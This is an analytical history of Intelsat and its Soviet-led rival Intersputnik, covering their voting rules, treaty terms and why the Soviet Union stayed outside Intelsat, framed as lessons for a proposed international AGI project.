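# Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, and its lessons for a joint AI project

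## Intelsat and Intersputnik in outline

Intersputnik is an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications, based in Moscow. The Soviet Union and eight allied states founded it in 1971 as an alternative to Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners had owned and run a global communications satellite system since 1964. Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade and became a private company in 2001. Intersputnik stayed far smaller and still exists.

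In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) proposed early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can match the most able people at practically any economically valuable mental work. They mention Intersputnik only briefly, as a system that "remained tiny compared to Intelsat". That does not settle whether a great power outside an AI project would also end up with a tiny rival, which depends a good deal on what the two satellite organisations owned and who controlled them.

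### Satellites, earth stations and the value of one network

A communications satellite relays radio signals between earth stations, which are ground installations with large antennas. One station sends a signal up to the satellite, where a transponder strengthens it and retransmits it to the ground. Another station receives it and passes it into the local telephone or television network.

Engineers and lawyers distinguish the earth stations from the "space segment". The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), which contains the 1964 treaty text, defines the space segment as the satellites plus the tracking, control and command facilities that keep them working. Intelsat's members owned the space segment jointly, in proportion to what each had paid towards it. National telephone authorities or companies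 owned the earth stations, but each station needed the approval of Intelsat's governing committee to use an Intelsat satellite.

Most of Intelsat's satellites flew in geostationary orbit, about 35,780 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so appears fixed in the sky. Pelton explains in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that this orbit is attractive because one satellite covers almost a third of the Earth's surface, and three of them, over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, can make up a global network. Pelton worked for Intelsat's first manager and later for Intelsat itself, so his account is that of a fond insider.

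A network of this kind becomes more valuable to each user as more users join. If a hundred countries have one earth station each, a single network allows 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 direct links between them. Two unconnected networks of fifty allow only 2,450. An uneven split does less damage overall, but nearly all of it falls on the smaller group. With ninety countries on one network and ten on the other, a country in the large group keeps 89 of its 99 possible partners, while a country in the small group keeps nine. This count is crude because some links are worth far more than others. In the early 1960s, most of the expected international telephone traffic was between the United States and Europe, and a country whose trade and politics lay mainly within the small group would lose less than the arithmetic suggests. It could also pay for a second antenna and use both networks.

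Cost also favoured a single network. A satellite costs about the same to build and launch whether its circuits are full or idle, so a single operator can spread the expense over more traffic. Economists of the period called telecommunications a "natural monopoly" for this reason. By Pelton's figures, Intelsat's yearly charge for a voice circuit fell from an initial $64,000 to $32,000 by the end of the 1960s and about $10,000 in the early 1980s. Better satellites and digital techniques account for much of that fall, so it does not measure the benefit of having one network. Callers did not receive the full saving, because the national telephone monopolies that bought the circuits often kept their own prices high. The gain in connections is clearer. Before satellites, a call between South America and Africa had to travel by cable through North America and Europe, and afterwards it could go direct.

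### How Intelsat began

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech to Congress that set the goal of a Moon landing. MacAskill and Hadshar give several motives for the decision. The country trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites, so a global system offered a quick success. It would also extend American influence in developing countries. Without government action, the system would probably have been run by AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

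Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. It provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a global system with other countries. The company's own chronology, COMSAT (1978), dates its formation to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph carriers took half the shares and the public took the other half. The President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

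American officials at first imagined a series of bilateral deals. European governments, knowing they could not yet build their own system, negotiated as a bloc and held out for an international organisation. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Two interim agreements followed on 20 August 1964, one for governments and one for the bodies that would put up the money, such as Comsat or the British Post Office. They committed the parties to "a single global commercial communications satellite system", open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The Soviet Union was eligible, but it objected to American control and stayed out.

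Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. NASA launched it on 6 April 1965, and it became known as Early Bird. It could carry 240 voice circuits or one television channel across the Atlantic. A transatlantic cable then carried thirty-odd circuits, or about seventy with a technique that tended to clip speakers' words. The goal in the 1964 agreement was basic global coverage by late 1967. Intelsat reached it in 1969, in time for the broadcast of the Moon landing.

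### Votes under the interim agreements

Comsat managed the system day to day, under a committee of the larger investors. A member's votes on that committee equalled its quota, which was also the percentage of costs it contributed. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

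The quota table at the end of the UK Foreign Office text lists nineteen countries. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75%, Italy 2.2%, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0% each. Ten smaller European holders shared the remaining 5.7%. Ordinary questions were decided by a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat, which held the US quota, could carry them alone. But a meeting needed a quorum, which required other members with at least 8.5 votes.

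Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority. They included the type of satellite, budgets, charges for use, large contracts, launches, standards for earth stations and the financial terms for countries that joined late. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5, which at first meant 73.5 votes. All the other members together had 39.0, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. The United States also needed partners. France and West Germany together had 12.2 votes, just short of enough, but Britain with either of them was sufficient. The European members had 30.5 votes and could block any of the fourteen if they acted together, since the only other partners, Canada, Australia and Japan, had 8.5 between them.

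On some matters they could do so for only sixty days. After that, the required margin dropped to 8.5 votes for choosing the satellite for global coverage, and for budget items, contracts and launches that served the system's first phases. MacAskill and Hadshar observe that Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes, so a united Europe could delay such decisions but not stop them. This match did not last, because the margins were fixed numbers of votes while the founders' quotas shrank as new members joined.

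The treaty limited that shrinkage. New members could take at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders gave up votes in proportion to their quotas. Even with the 17% fully taken up, the founders would keep 83% of their original votes, which for the United States comes to

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6.

The United States would thus hold a majority for as long as the interim agreements lasted. Canada, Australia and Japan would by then have only 7.1 votes, so the United States would have needed at least one more partner to reach 8.5. The treaty's table gives the original American share as 61.0%, and with that figure the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%, which cannot be right because full dilution would reduce it to 49.9%, below the floor of 50.5% that they also report. They probably transposed the digits.

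The committee rarely held formal votes and settled most questions unanimously, but its members did not always agree. In the mid-1960s NASA wanted an extra satellite to link its tracking ships during the Apollo programme, and offered to pay for it. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that it would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries, including Switzerland, were waiting to use. After a heated discussion the committee put NASA's satellite first. Pelton credits the American chairman's powers of persuasion, but the chairman's company also held three-fifths of the votes, which gave him a strong position from the start.

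### What the definitive agreements changed

The interim agreements obliged the members to negotiate a permanent settlement. This obligation was largely a concession to Europe, because all sides expected the American technical lead to narrow, and with it the American bargaining advantage. Talks began in 1969. Governments could sign the definitive agreements from 20 August 1971, and they came into force on 12 February 1973. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

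Votes on the new Board of Governors still followed use of the system, but no member could now cast more than 40% of them. Any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. A decision of substance needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all the governors except three, regardless of how many votes they had. At the 40% cap, the United States could prevent approval by the first route alone, since the rest had only 60%. To prevent approval by the second, it needed three other governors on its side, on a board of twenty or more. The United States had therefore lost the absolute veto of 1964, but it needed only those three allies to block a decision.

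The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties in which each state had one vote. The Assembly could amend the agreement, but on general policy it could do little more than make recommendations.

Comsat lost management of the system but kept a contract for technical and operational services until February 1979, six years after the agreement came into force. A Director General answerable to the Board then took over completely.

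The last large change allowed members to set up or use separate satellites if they followed a procedure, though the preamble still gave a single global system as the aim. For international telephone and television services, a member first had to consult the Assembly, which considered whether the plan was technically compatible with Intelsat's satellites and whether it would cause the organisation "significant economic harm". The Assembly had six months to respond, and it could only make recommendations, not forbid the plan. Members had to consult even if they wanted to send international traffic over somebody else's satellites, but countries outside Intelsat did not have to consult it.

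### Intersputnik

Three months after Intelsat's definitive agreements opened for signature, nine states concluded the Intersputnik treaty in Moscow: Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. The registered text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (1973), is dated 15 November 1971. The treaty came into force on 12 July 1972, according to the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy, *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik International System*. Its preamble gives the purpose as strengthening economic, scientific, technical and cultural relations through satellite communications and broadcasting, on the basis of respect for sovereignty and equality between states. Each member had one vote, in keeping with that language and in contrast to Intelsat's committee. Intersputnik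 is still based in Moscow and now has 25 member states.

| Date | Intelsat | Intersputnik and the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1962 | US Congress passes the Communications Satellite Act | |
| August 1964 | Interim agreements; the United States has 61.0% of the votes | |
| 1965 | Early Bird, the first Intelsat satellite, enters service | Soviet Union launches Molniya, its first communications satellite |
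| 1968 | Committee reports on options for a permanent organisation | Soviet Union proposes Intersputnik |
| 1969 | Global coverage; talks on the definitive agreements begin | |
| 1971 | Definitive agreements open for signature (20 August) | Nine states conclude the founding treaty (15 November) |
| July 1972 | | Founding treaty comes into force |
| February 1973 | Definitive agreements come into force, with a 40% cap on any member's votes | |
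| February 1979 | Comsat's management contract ends | |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company | Intersputnik remains intergovernmental |
| July 2025 | SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, buys Intelsat | |

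## Why the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and proposed its own system

The Soviet Union was free to join Intelsat in 1964, and American officials had spent a year trying to interest it in joining. It declined, publicly attacked the organisation, and founded a smaller one with its allies in 1971. Whether the Americans could have prevented this depends on why Moscow stayed out, because different reasons for staying out of a joint project call for different remedies.

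### Exclusion by rule, by terms and by preference

Exclusion by rule means the project's rules bar a state, whatever that state wants. Exclusion by terms means the state may join and would gain from joining, but will not accept the votes, costs or obligations on offer. Exclusion by preference means the state would stay out even on generous terms, because it has little use for what the project provides or because it wants its own system.

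A membership clause usually shows whether a rule bars a country from joining. It is harder to tell whether a government stayed out because of the terms or because it never meant to join, since it has good reason to complain about the terms in either case. Useful evidence includes what the government told the other side in private, what it would have gained from membership, and whether its position changed when the terms did.

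The Soviet Union was eligible to join Intelsat because it belonged to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). But the ITU membership requirement excluded several other communist states, and Moscow complained about this.

### American approaches and the Geneva talks

The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for talks with the Europeans in Rome in February 1964, lists several American approaches to the Soviet government. Washington suggested exploratory talks in February 1963. American delegates sounded out their Soviet counterparts at an ITU conference on space communications that autumn. Ambassador Kohler raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in November, and other officials tried again at the United Nations in December. None of these approaches got a positive answer. The delegation in Rome could call Soviet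 participation a desirable objective, but it was not to let Soviet reluctance delay the system.

Moscow agreed to talk that same month. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, suspected that the American negotiations with Europe had prompted the change, according to an editorial note in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of the department's diplomatic documents. He advised holding the Soviet talks in June. By then, he wrote, the other negotiations should have advanced far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal".

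The note does not explain which risks Chayes meant. He may have feared that Soviet diplomats would exploit the quarrels between Washington and the Europeans, which they were following closely. In April a Soviet embassy official told the president of Comsat that he had heard the negotiations called a "telephone war". Chayes may also have wanted Moscow to find the main rules already settled, as it did. The two sides met in Geneva on 15 June 1964, about nine weeks before the interim agreements.

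The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* gives the American account of the first day. A Soviet delegation of six, led by Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, asked why the Americans calculated future demand from telephone traffic and gave so little weight to television. They objected on the same grounds to the American voting majority, which was based on the same figures. They also objected that after six months the organisation could set the terms for new members, and might impose onerous ones on countries too poor to join at the start. In their view, this violated a United Nations resolution on outer space that the United States had sponsored.

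Chayes replied that burdensome terms would breach both the planned agreements and American law. The Americans offered nothing on control, and they ended the day by explaining why the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

Blagonravov also claimed that he had expected a joint Soviet-American system ever since his 1962 talks with Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks lists weather satellites, telemetry and the mapping of the Earth's magnetic field as the topics of the first round. If he really did expect a shared communications network, he expected much more than the two men had begun to discuss.

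The Geneva meeting is still some evidence that the terms mattered to the Soviet Union. Before the agreements existed, its delegates complained about votes and telephone traffic directly to the people who could have changed the terms. But they asked few questions, and their government had not taken up invitations for a year.

### Why Washington chose a few partners

William Gilbert Carter worked on satellite communications at the State Department from 1962 to 1964. In *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985), he described how the Americans chose their negotiating partners. Some officials had wanted to take the plan to a body like the United Nations, where each country would have one vote. Carter and most of his colleagues thought such a forum would debate for years without result. Congress and the White House were pressing for speed, which Carter attributed to the contest with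 Moscow since Sputnik, the first satellite.

The negotiators therefore began with the countries whose participation would make the system profitable. Western Europe came first because most American overseas traffic was with that region. Canada was an easy choice, and Australia and Japan followed. MacAskill and Hadshar note that Washington expected to win over developing countries later without much difficulty. The Soviet Union had nothing the system needed commercially.

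Carter's argument about speed is plausible, but the 1963 ITU conference gives it only partial support. Every country there had one vote, and by Carter's account the Soviet Union controlled a fair number of votes. Developing countries had little reason to give up radio frequencies to a system they did not expect to use. Yet after heavy American lobbying, the conference allocated enough frequencies for a commercial system within about two months. But dividing up frequencies is a narrower task than deciding who will own and run a network, so this success does not show that a worldwide negotiation over Intelsat would have gone as well.

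Carter also recalled that the Americans had a policy of avoiding anything they knew would keep the Russians out. He was speaking two decades later, as an Intelsat employee, and the policy seems less accommodating in the documents of 1964. The position paper for Rome lists among the American objectives that the system should "reflect US political and technological leadership". It also recommends making full use of American bargaining power while the lead in rockets and satellites lasted. Officials who wanted the system to be a visible victory over the Soviet Union could hardly offer it an equal part.

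### The Soviet objections

After 1964 Soviet spokesmen frequently denounced Intelsat as a capitalist venture controlled by American business. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a secret memorandum by the agency's economists that is now partly public, records that they objected mainly to Intelsat's weighted voting, its aim of a single global system and its rule on ITU membership.

The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes if it had joined Intelsat in 1964, against 61% for the United States. Although it was one of the world's two space powers, the Soviet Union would have ranked among the ten smallest European holders, which averaged just under 0.6%. It probably would not have had its own seat on the governing committee.

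The CIA's figure of 0.5% was so low because the quotas were based on international telephone traffic. Rocket launches did not count, nor did domestic calls such as those from Moscow to Leningrad. The allowance for very long domestic calls, which had raised the American share, might have raised the Soviet share too, at least if it covered calls over land, since Moscow and Vladivostok are over six thousand kilometres apart. The CIA did not explain how it calculated its figure, and it may have left such calls out. Counting television would probably also have raised the Soviet share, which may be why the delegates in Geneva kept bringing it up.

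A more favourable count would still not have given Moscow much power. Suppose that the Soviet Union had joined late and received the entire 17% of the votes that the interim agreements reserved for new members. The United States would have kept 50.6 votes and the other founders

39.0 × 0.83 = 32.4.

The most important decisions would then have needed 50.6 + 12.5 = 63.1 votes. The United States and the other founders together had 83, so they could have passed any of these decisions against Soviet opposition. Under the interim agreements, no latecomer could have blocked these decisions alone, however the negotiators measured its traffic.

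The Soviet authorities took the phrase "single global commercial communications satellite system" as hostile to any other system, including Molniya, the satellite network they began launching in April 1965. There was a technical case for a single system. A 1967 committee paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* argues that satellite signals cross national borders and that satellites can both cause and suffer interference. But separate operators can also avoid interference by agreeing on frequencies and positions, so this is a stronger argument for coordination than for a monopoly.

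American officials did want to use the single-system principle against rivals, as Moscow believed. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a November memorandum from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, recommended that the United States refuse to launch any foreign communications satellite whose use would conflict with Intelsat's aims. Canada wanted a domestic system, and France wanted a launch for its Symphonie satellite. The office feared that concessions to them would encourage regional systems and help the Soviet Union develop Intersputnik. It accepted that the United States could not stop a country with its own rockets, so the threat to refuse launches worked only against states that needed American ones.

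The ITU rule kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China, which were not ITU members. Moscow claimed that this was the rule's purpose. The CIA reported the charge without endorsing it, and the rule may have had an innocent purpose, since using an existing membership list saved Intelsat from deciding which governments to recognise. Of Intersputnik's nine founders, only East Germany, an important Soviet ally, was on the CIA's list of excluded countries. The other eight, including Cuba and the Soviet Union, could have applied to Intelsat, so the rule alone does not explain why Moscow stayed out.

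Another possible obstacle to Soviet membership, which the CIA did not list, was an American plan for a satellite system shared with the military. In the first half of 1964 the US Defense Department and Comsat were negotiating over such a system, with nearly half of its capacity for military use. According to documents collected by the State Department, Sweden and Austria reportedly said flatly that they could not take part in it. James O'Connell, President Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the plan could drive other countries away and make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. The American military eventually built separate satellites. The telegram on the first day in Geneva mentions no Soviet complaint about the plan, but the plan can hardly have made membership more attractive.

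### How much Moscow needed Intelsat

The evidence that the Soviet Union had little use for an international network is indirect. The 0.5% estimate is a rough measure of how few international calls it made. The CIA added that Eastern Europe's limited international traffic could hardly justify the earth stations planned for Intersputnik economically. It expected their main civilian use to be exchanging television programmes, with better military communications for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, as a bonus.

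Much of the Soviet demand for long-distance circuits must have been domestic, although neither the CIA nor the White House telecommunications office put a number on it. The Soviet Union stretched across eleven time zones, and it could use satellites to link its own cities and carry television to remote regions without any foreign partner. Molniya's orbit suited that task because it gave good coverage of the northern hemisphere. The White House office expected the Soviet Union to place a satellite over the Indian Ocean, and estimated that even this one would reach 90% of the Soviet population, as well as India, Egypt and other countries.

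This makes the Soviet objection to weighted voting harder to interpret. A country with little international traffic received few votes in Intelsat, which made the terms look insulting, but it also had little to gain by joining. France and Britain disliked American control just as openly, but they had too much transatlantic traffic to leave over it.

Moscow still apparently wanted some of Intelsat's services without joining, however. By 1972 Soviet officials were asking whether they could make commercial use of spare capacity at an Intelsat-type earth station, and what rules applied to nonmembers.

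### From the first draft to the treaty

Soviet spokesmen hinted at a separate socialist system soon after Intelsat began. In April 1967 the Soviet Union called a conference on space cooperation among socialist countries and presented the first concrete plan, a draft proposal for an organisation named Intersputnik. According to the CIA, all eight states that later founded Intersputnik with the Soviet Union initialled the draft. Working groups met in Sofia that October and in Budapest in June 1968, where they adopted a draft agreement as the basis for further study.

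A Soviet planning paper for the Budapest meeting proposed developing the system in stages. The members would begin with research and design, then build a limited number of ground stations and test them with Molniya satellites. Regular operation would follow, using satellites in geostationary orbit and possibly some in elliptical orbits such as Molniya's. The paper had no timetable, and the CIA concluded that Intersputnik was still little more than a concept.

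In August 1968 the Soviet Union and seven of its partners submitted the plan to the United Nations during its Vienna conference on the peaceful uses of outer space. East Germany, which was not yet a UN member, was not a sponsor. The proposal answered Intelsat by opening membership to any country and giving each member one vote in the governing body. This let Moscow present itself as the defender of small states against American control. The CIA thought the voting rule was meant to attract attention.

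On the night of 20 August, while the conference was in session, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors. Troops from three other sponsors, Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland, took part. The invasion made it very difficult to persuade neutral countries that the Soviet Union would treat its partners as equals.

The proposal mattered in Washington mainly because negotiations over Intelsat's permanent rules were approaching. The Office of Telecommunications Management worried that France wanted to break Intelsat up into a loose confederation, with the Americas under the United States, Europe and Africa under France, and Asia under the Soviet Union. It also recommended that countries outside Intelsat attend the February 1969 conference only as observers, who could speak with the chairman's permission but could not vote. The list of papers in *Assorted Documents, 1968-1969* includes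 a statement by a Soviet observer to one of the committees, so Moscow was heard when the members reconsidered Intelsat's terms, though it had no vote.

Intersputnik advanced slowly in the meantime. Its working groups met in Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Romania and Poland between December 1968 and June 1971. Bulgaria and Hungary had already hosted meetings, so the CIA read the rotation as a display of equality. Little from these meetings became public. By May 1972, the agency had still seen no sign of earth stations under construction in the partner countries, apart from one that the Soviet Union had built in Mongolia in 1969.

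The nine governments concluded the treaty in Moscow in November 1971, four and a half years after the first draft. The text differed little from the one submitted in Vienna. Its main addition was legal personality, which allowed Intersputnik to make contracts, own property and take part in lawsuits. The Soviet Union launched its first Molniya-2 satellite that month and still had to test it before regular service could begin. By then Intelsat had 83 members and a working global system.

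In 1964 the Soviet Union had neither a communications satellite in orbit nor a plan for sharing one. It wanted independence years before it set up a rival organisation, which weakens the explanation that it stayed out of Intelsat because it already had one ready.

### Whether better terms would have brought Moscow in

Historians who have worked in the archives give some support to the view that American terms kept other countries at a distance. Siddiqi (2025), in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, reviews Slotten's 2022 history of the founding of Intelsat. In Slotten's account, the Americans spoke of a system for the whole world but invited few countries from outside Western Europe to the negotiations, and they used their economic and technical strength to make influence in it depend on investment. Siddiqi still thinks Slotten is too kind to American motives, and suspects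 that the offers to poorer countries were small favours in exchange for rules that secured American dominance for decades.

Neither Slotten's account nor Siddiqi's criticism proves that the Americans set the voting formula to keep the Soviet Union out. The formula gave a large share to countries with heavy traffic, and Washington had picked those countries because it needed their traffic. The Soviet share would have been low even if nobody had thought about Moscow. Chayes's advice on timing is better evidence of intent, because it shows a senior official trying to limit what Soviet participation could change.

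Evans and Lundgren's *No Heavenly Bodies* (2023) describes how the Soviet Union and other socialist countries helped build satellite communications, including links across the Iron Curtain. The book helps correct the picture of two sealed blocs, since a government could stay out of Intelsat and still negotiate and exchange signals with its members.

Intelsat's reform partly tests whether the Soviet Union stayed out because of its objections or because it preferred its own system. The 40% cap on votes and the procedure for separate satellites both met Soviet complaints to some degree, yet Moscow signed the Intersputnik treaty three months after Intelsat's definitive agreements opened for signature, which suggests a preference for its own system. But the reform kept the rules that would have hurt the Soviet Union most, since votes still depended on use and membership still depended on the ITU.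 In 1972 the CIA thought that excessive American power within Intelsat was still keeping the Soviet Union from joining, although Moscow's attitude had softened from open hostility to a wish for limited cooperation.

The Soviet Union later joined Inmarsat, the international organisation for satellite communication with ships, even though votes there also depended on investment. Moscow could evidently accept weighted voting when the service was useful and its share was respectable.

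The Soviet Union seems to have stayed out mainly because of the terms offered, and partly because it had little interest in joining. A larger Soviet quota, a clear right to keep Molniya and an opening for East Germany might have led to serious negotiations in 1964, but probably not to full membership. Moscow wanted a share of control that matched its standing as a space power, and the Americans had started the project partly to show that they were ahead in this field. More modest terms, such as a right to buy circuits without joining, had a better chance because they would have given the Soviet Union the part of the service it could use without raising the question of control.

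## Equal votes and Soviet control in Intersputnik

After objecting to Intelsat's weighted votes, the Soviet Union accepted a single vote in Intersputnik, the same as Mongolia's. A vote is a form of formal control, which is power over decisions that the rules give a member. Other forms include a veto and the right to appoint an official. Members with equal votes may not have equal power, because a member can also have material control, which comes from owning what the organisation cannot do without. A landlord with one vote in ten on a club's committee can stop any event by refusing the room if the club has nowhere else to meet. Intersputnik could not operate without satellites and rockets, and in 1971 the Soviet Union was the only member that had them.

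### The Board and the Directorate

Article 12 of the treaty, in the text registered with the United Nations, created a Board on which each member had one representative and one vote. The Board approved plans for acquiring, leasing and launching satellites and set their specifications. It also allocated channels, set charges, approved the budget and decided whether members' earth stations met the technical requirements. It met at least once a year. The chair rotated among members in Russian alphabetical order, which put Bulgaria first and the Soviet Union eighth of the nine founders.

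The Board had to seek unanimity. If members could not all agree, a decision needed the votes of at least two-thirds of all members to pass. Under Article 12.7, a member that had not supported the decision could submit a written reservation and so not be bound by it, but could still join in later. Hosková (1995), in *Intersputnik – New Legal Developments*, traces this clause to the "interests principle" of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic organisation of socialist states, which likewise let members stay out of decisions they did not want.

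Article 13 put a Director-General in charge of a permanent staff, the Directorate. The Board elected him for four years, and his deputy had to come from a different country. He drafted the budget and the development plans and negotiated for satellites and launches, but he answered to the Board and could act only within the authority it gave him. The CIA pointed out that he did the jobs that Intelsat then divided between a secretary general and Comsat.

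The headquarters in Moscow gave the Soviet government some further influence. Under Article 9, Soviet law applied there to anything the treaty and separate agreements did not cover. Intersputnik did not conclude its headquarters agreement with the government until September 1977, five years after the treaty came into force, according to *«Интерспутник»*, an article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*.

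### Counting the votes

A decision needed votes from at least two-thirds of the members, so more than one-third could block it by withholding their support.

| Members | Votes needed to decide | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (July 1972, when the treaty came into force) | 4 | 3 |
| 8 (end of 1972) | 6 | 3 |
| 9 (all the founders) | 6 | 4 |
| 14 (1984) | 10 | 5 |

The first two rows differ from the third because the founders ratified the treaty at different times, and Romania had not ratified it by the end of 1972. The figure of fourteen comes from Downing's mid-1980s survey, *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*.

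The Soviet Union could neither carry nor block a decision alone. With nine members, it needed five others to carry a decision and three others to block one. With fourteen, it needed nine and four. Because the rule counted all members and not only those present, an absence or abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

The founders had no formal way to keep newcomers out. Under Article 22, any government could join by declaring that it shared Intersputnik's goals and accepted its obligations, and depositing a document with the Soviet government. The Board merely took note of the declaration. Five newcomers acting together could therefore block the nine founders, and eighteen could outvote them, since they would hold two-thirds of the twenty-seven votes. By 1984 Intersputnik had five newcomers, all friendly to Moscow.

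### Payment, amendment and withdrawal

Intersputnik's members had equal votes, but under Article 15 they would contribute to a common fund in proportion to their use of the channels and receive profits in proportion to their contributions. A state that used 60% of the channels would thus pay 60% of the contributions and receive 60% of the profits, but it would have 11% of the votes on a Board of nine. Intelsat, by contrast, linked votes as well as money to use.

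The Board also had limited power to raise funds. The member governments set the size of the common fund in a separate protocol, and the Board had to work within that limit. If the fund later needed to grow, only the members that agreed to the increase had to pay for it. This protected poor members from having to fund expensive projects, and the Soviet Union from having to fund projects it disliked.

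Similarly, under Article 24, an amendment took effect once two-thirds of the members approved it, but only for those that accepted it. Six of the nine founders could therefore change the treaty among themselves while the Soviet Union remained under the old text.

Article 17 allowed any member to withdraw. Withdrawal took effect at the end of the financial year in which a one-year notice period expired, so a member had to wait between one and two years to leave. It then received compensation based on its contributions to the fund, less an allowance for wear and obsolescence.

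If the Soviet Union had left, Intersputnik would have lost its satellites, whereas Mongolia's departure would have removed an earth station. Intersputnik would also have had nowhere to lease replacement satellites, because Article 4 allowed it to lease them only from members that had them.

### A satellite that Moscow opposes

Suppose the eight other founders want Intersputnik to own a satellite, but the Soviet Union is against it, perhaps because it needs its rockets for something else. The Board votes eight to one in favour. Only six votes were needed, so the Board has lawfully approved the satellite, its specifications and its launch.

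If the other eight members approved a satellite project that the Soviet Union opposed, it could submit a written reservation under Article 12.7 and the decision would not bind it. If the project required a larger common fund, the Soviet Union would not have to contribute to the increase. The eight would have to raise the money themselves and then find a manufacturer. Under Article 13, the Director-General was to negotiate with the industries of the member states, but among these only Soviet industry could supply a communications satellite.

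Even if the eight obtained a satellite elsewhere, they would still need to launch it. Article 6 left launching and operating Intersputnik's satellites to members with the necessary facilities, "on the basis of agreement" with the organisation. The Soviet Union was the only such member. If it declined to sign an agreement, the satellite would not be launched, even though the Board's decision would remain valid. The eight could lease a satellite instead, but the supplier would again be the Soviet Union.

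The other members might have found a legal argument in Article 6. Hosková considers the article unclear. It may have excluded launches by outsiders, or obliged a member with rockets to offer them to Intersputnik first. On the second reading, the Soviet Union would have broken the treaty by refusing to negotiate, and its reservation to a single Board decision would hardly have released it from that obligation. But the treaty named no court or arbitrator to hear the complaint.

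The eight could also have amended Article 6 to permit outside launchers, with two votes to spare. But they would then have needed another country's rocket, which for most of the 1970s meant an American one. The White House telecommunications office had already recommended refusing to launch satellites that conflicted with Intelsat's aims, and a satellite for Intelsat's communist rival would obviously have conflicted with them.

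If the Soviet Union alone wanted a satellite, it would lose the vote eight to one, but it could still build and launch the satellite as a national one. Intelsat's definitive agreements required members to consult before setting up a separate international system, but Intersputnik's treaty had no such rule. The other members could refuse to lease the satellite's channels or to connect their earth stations, which they owned under Article 4. Owning the stations gave them some material control, because an international link needs one at each end. The Soviet Union could still use the satellite for domestic traffic, which was probably most of what it needed.

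Article 12.7 gave every member the same right to stay out of a project, but that right gave the Soviet Union much more power than the other members. If Mongolia refused to take part in a satellite project, the rest could go ahead without it, whereas a Soviet refusal would end the project. Equal votes could not correct this. A stronger treaty might have obliged the Soviet Union to launch approved satellites at a fixed price, or allowed Intersputnik to buy launches elsewhere if the Soviet Union refused.

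### The dispute over Soviet dominance

Western and Soviet writers disagreed from the start about Intersputnik's independence. In 1973, W. von Kries argued in a West German journal of air and space law that only the Soviet Union could supply satellites and rockets, and that this meant "lasting dependence on the material space policy of its ruling member" (Downing's translation). An American writer named Doyle apparently took a similar view, though Downing knew his argument only through a Soviet reply to it.

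V. S. Vereshchetin, a Soviet specialist in space law, replied in a 1977 book that the treaty made the Director-General responsible to the Board, on which all members had equal votes. The Soviet government had no special right to give the Director-General orders. If he ignored the Board, it could refuse his budget or elect someone else at the end of his term.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Soviet officials could run Intersputnik without consulting the other members, but not to von Kries's point about the supply of rockets. The Director-General could faithfully carry out the Board's instruction to negotiate a launch and still fail to get one, because his duty to the Board did not bind the Soviet ministries he was negotiating with.

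Downing thought that neither side had offered evidence and that only further research could settle the matter, although he doubted that an already dominant country would refrain from dominating a joint organisation. He is a little hard on von Kries, because no other member could launch a communications satellite, and Articles 4 and 6 made that important. Von Kries had no evidence that Moscow had used its position to get its way on the Board, but he could hardly have had any in 1973, since Intersputnik was still in its experimental stage.

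In May 1972 the CIA had reached much the same conclusion as von Kries. It expected the Soviet Union to make Intersputnik's major policies because the Soviets had a monopoly on the technology, and thought the treaty's wording tactfully acknowledged as much. This too was a prediction, made by an agency of the rival power before the treaty was in force.

### How Intersputnik made decisions in practice

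Downing's survey records no vote that Moscow lost and no launch that it refused, either of which would help settle the argument. Their absence is weak evidence of harmony, because a Board that seeks unanimity tends to resolve disputes before it meets, and members would have had little reason to propose a satellite if they knew Moscow would not launch it. The evidence on how Intersputnik made decisions in the Soviet era is therefore mostly indirect.

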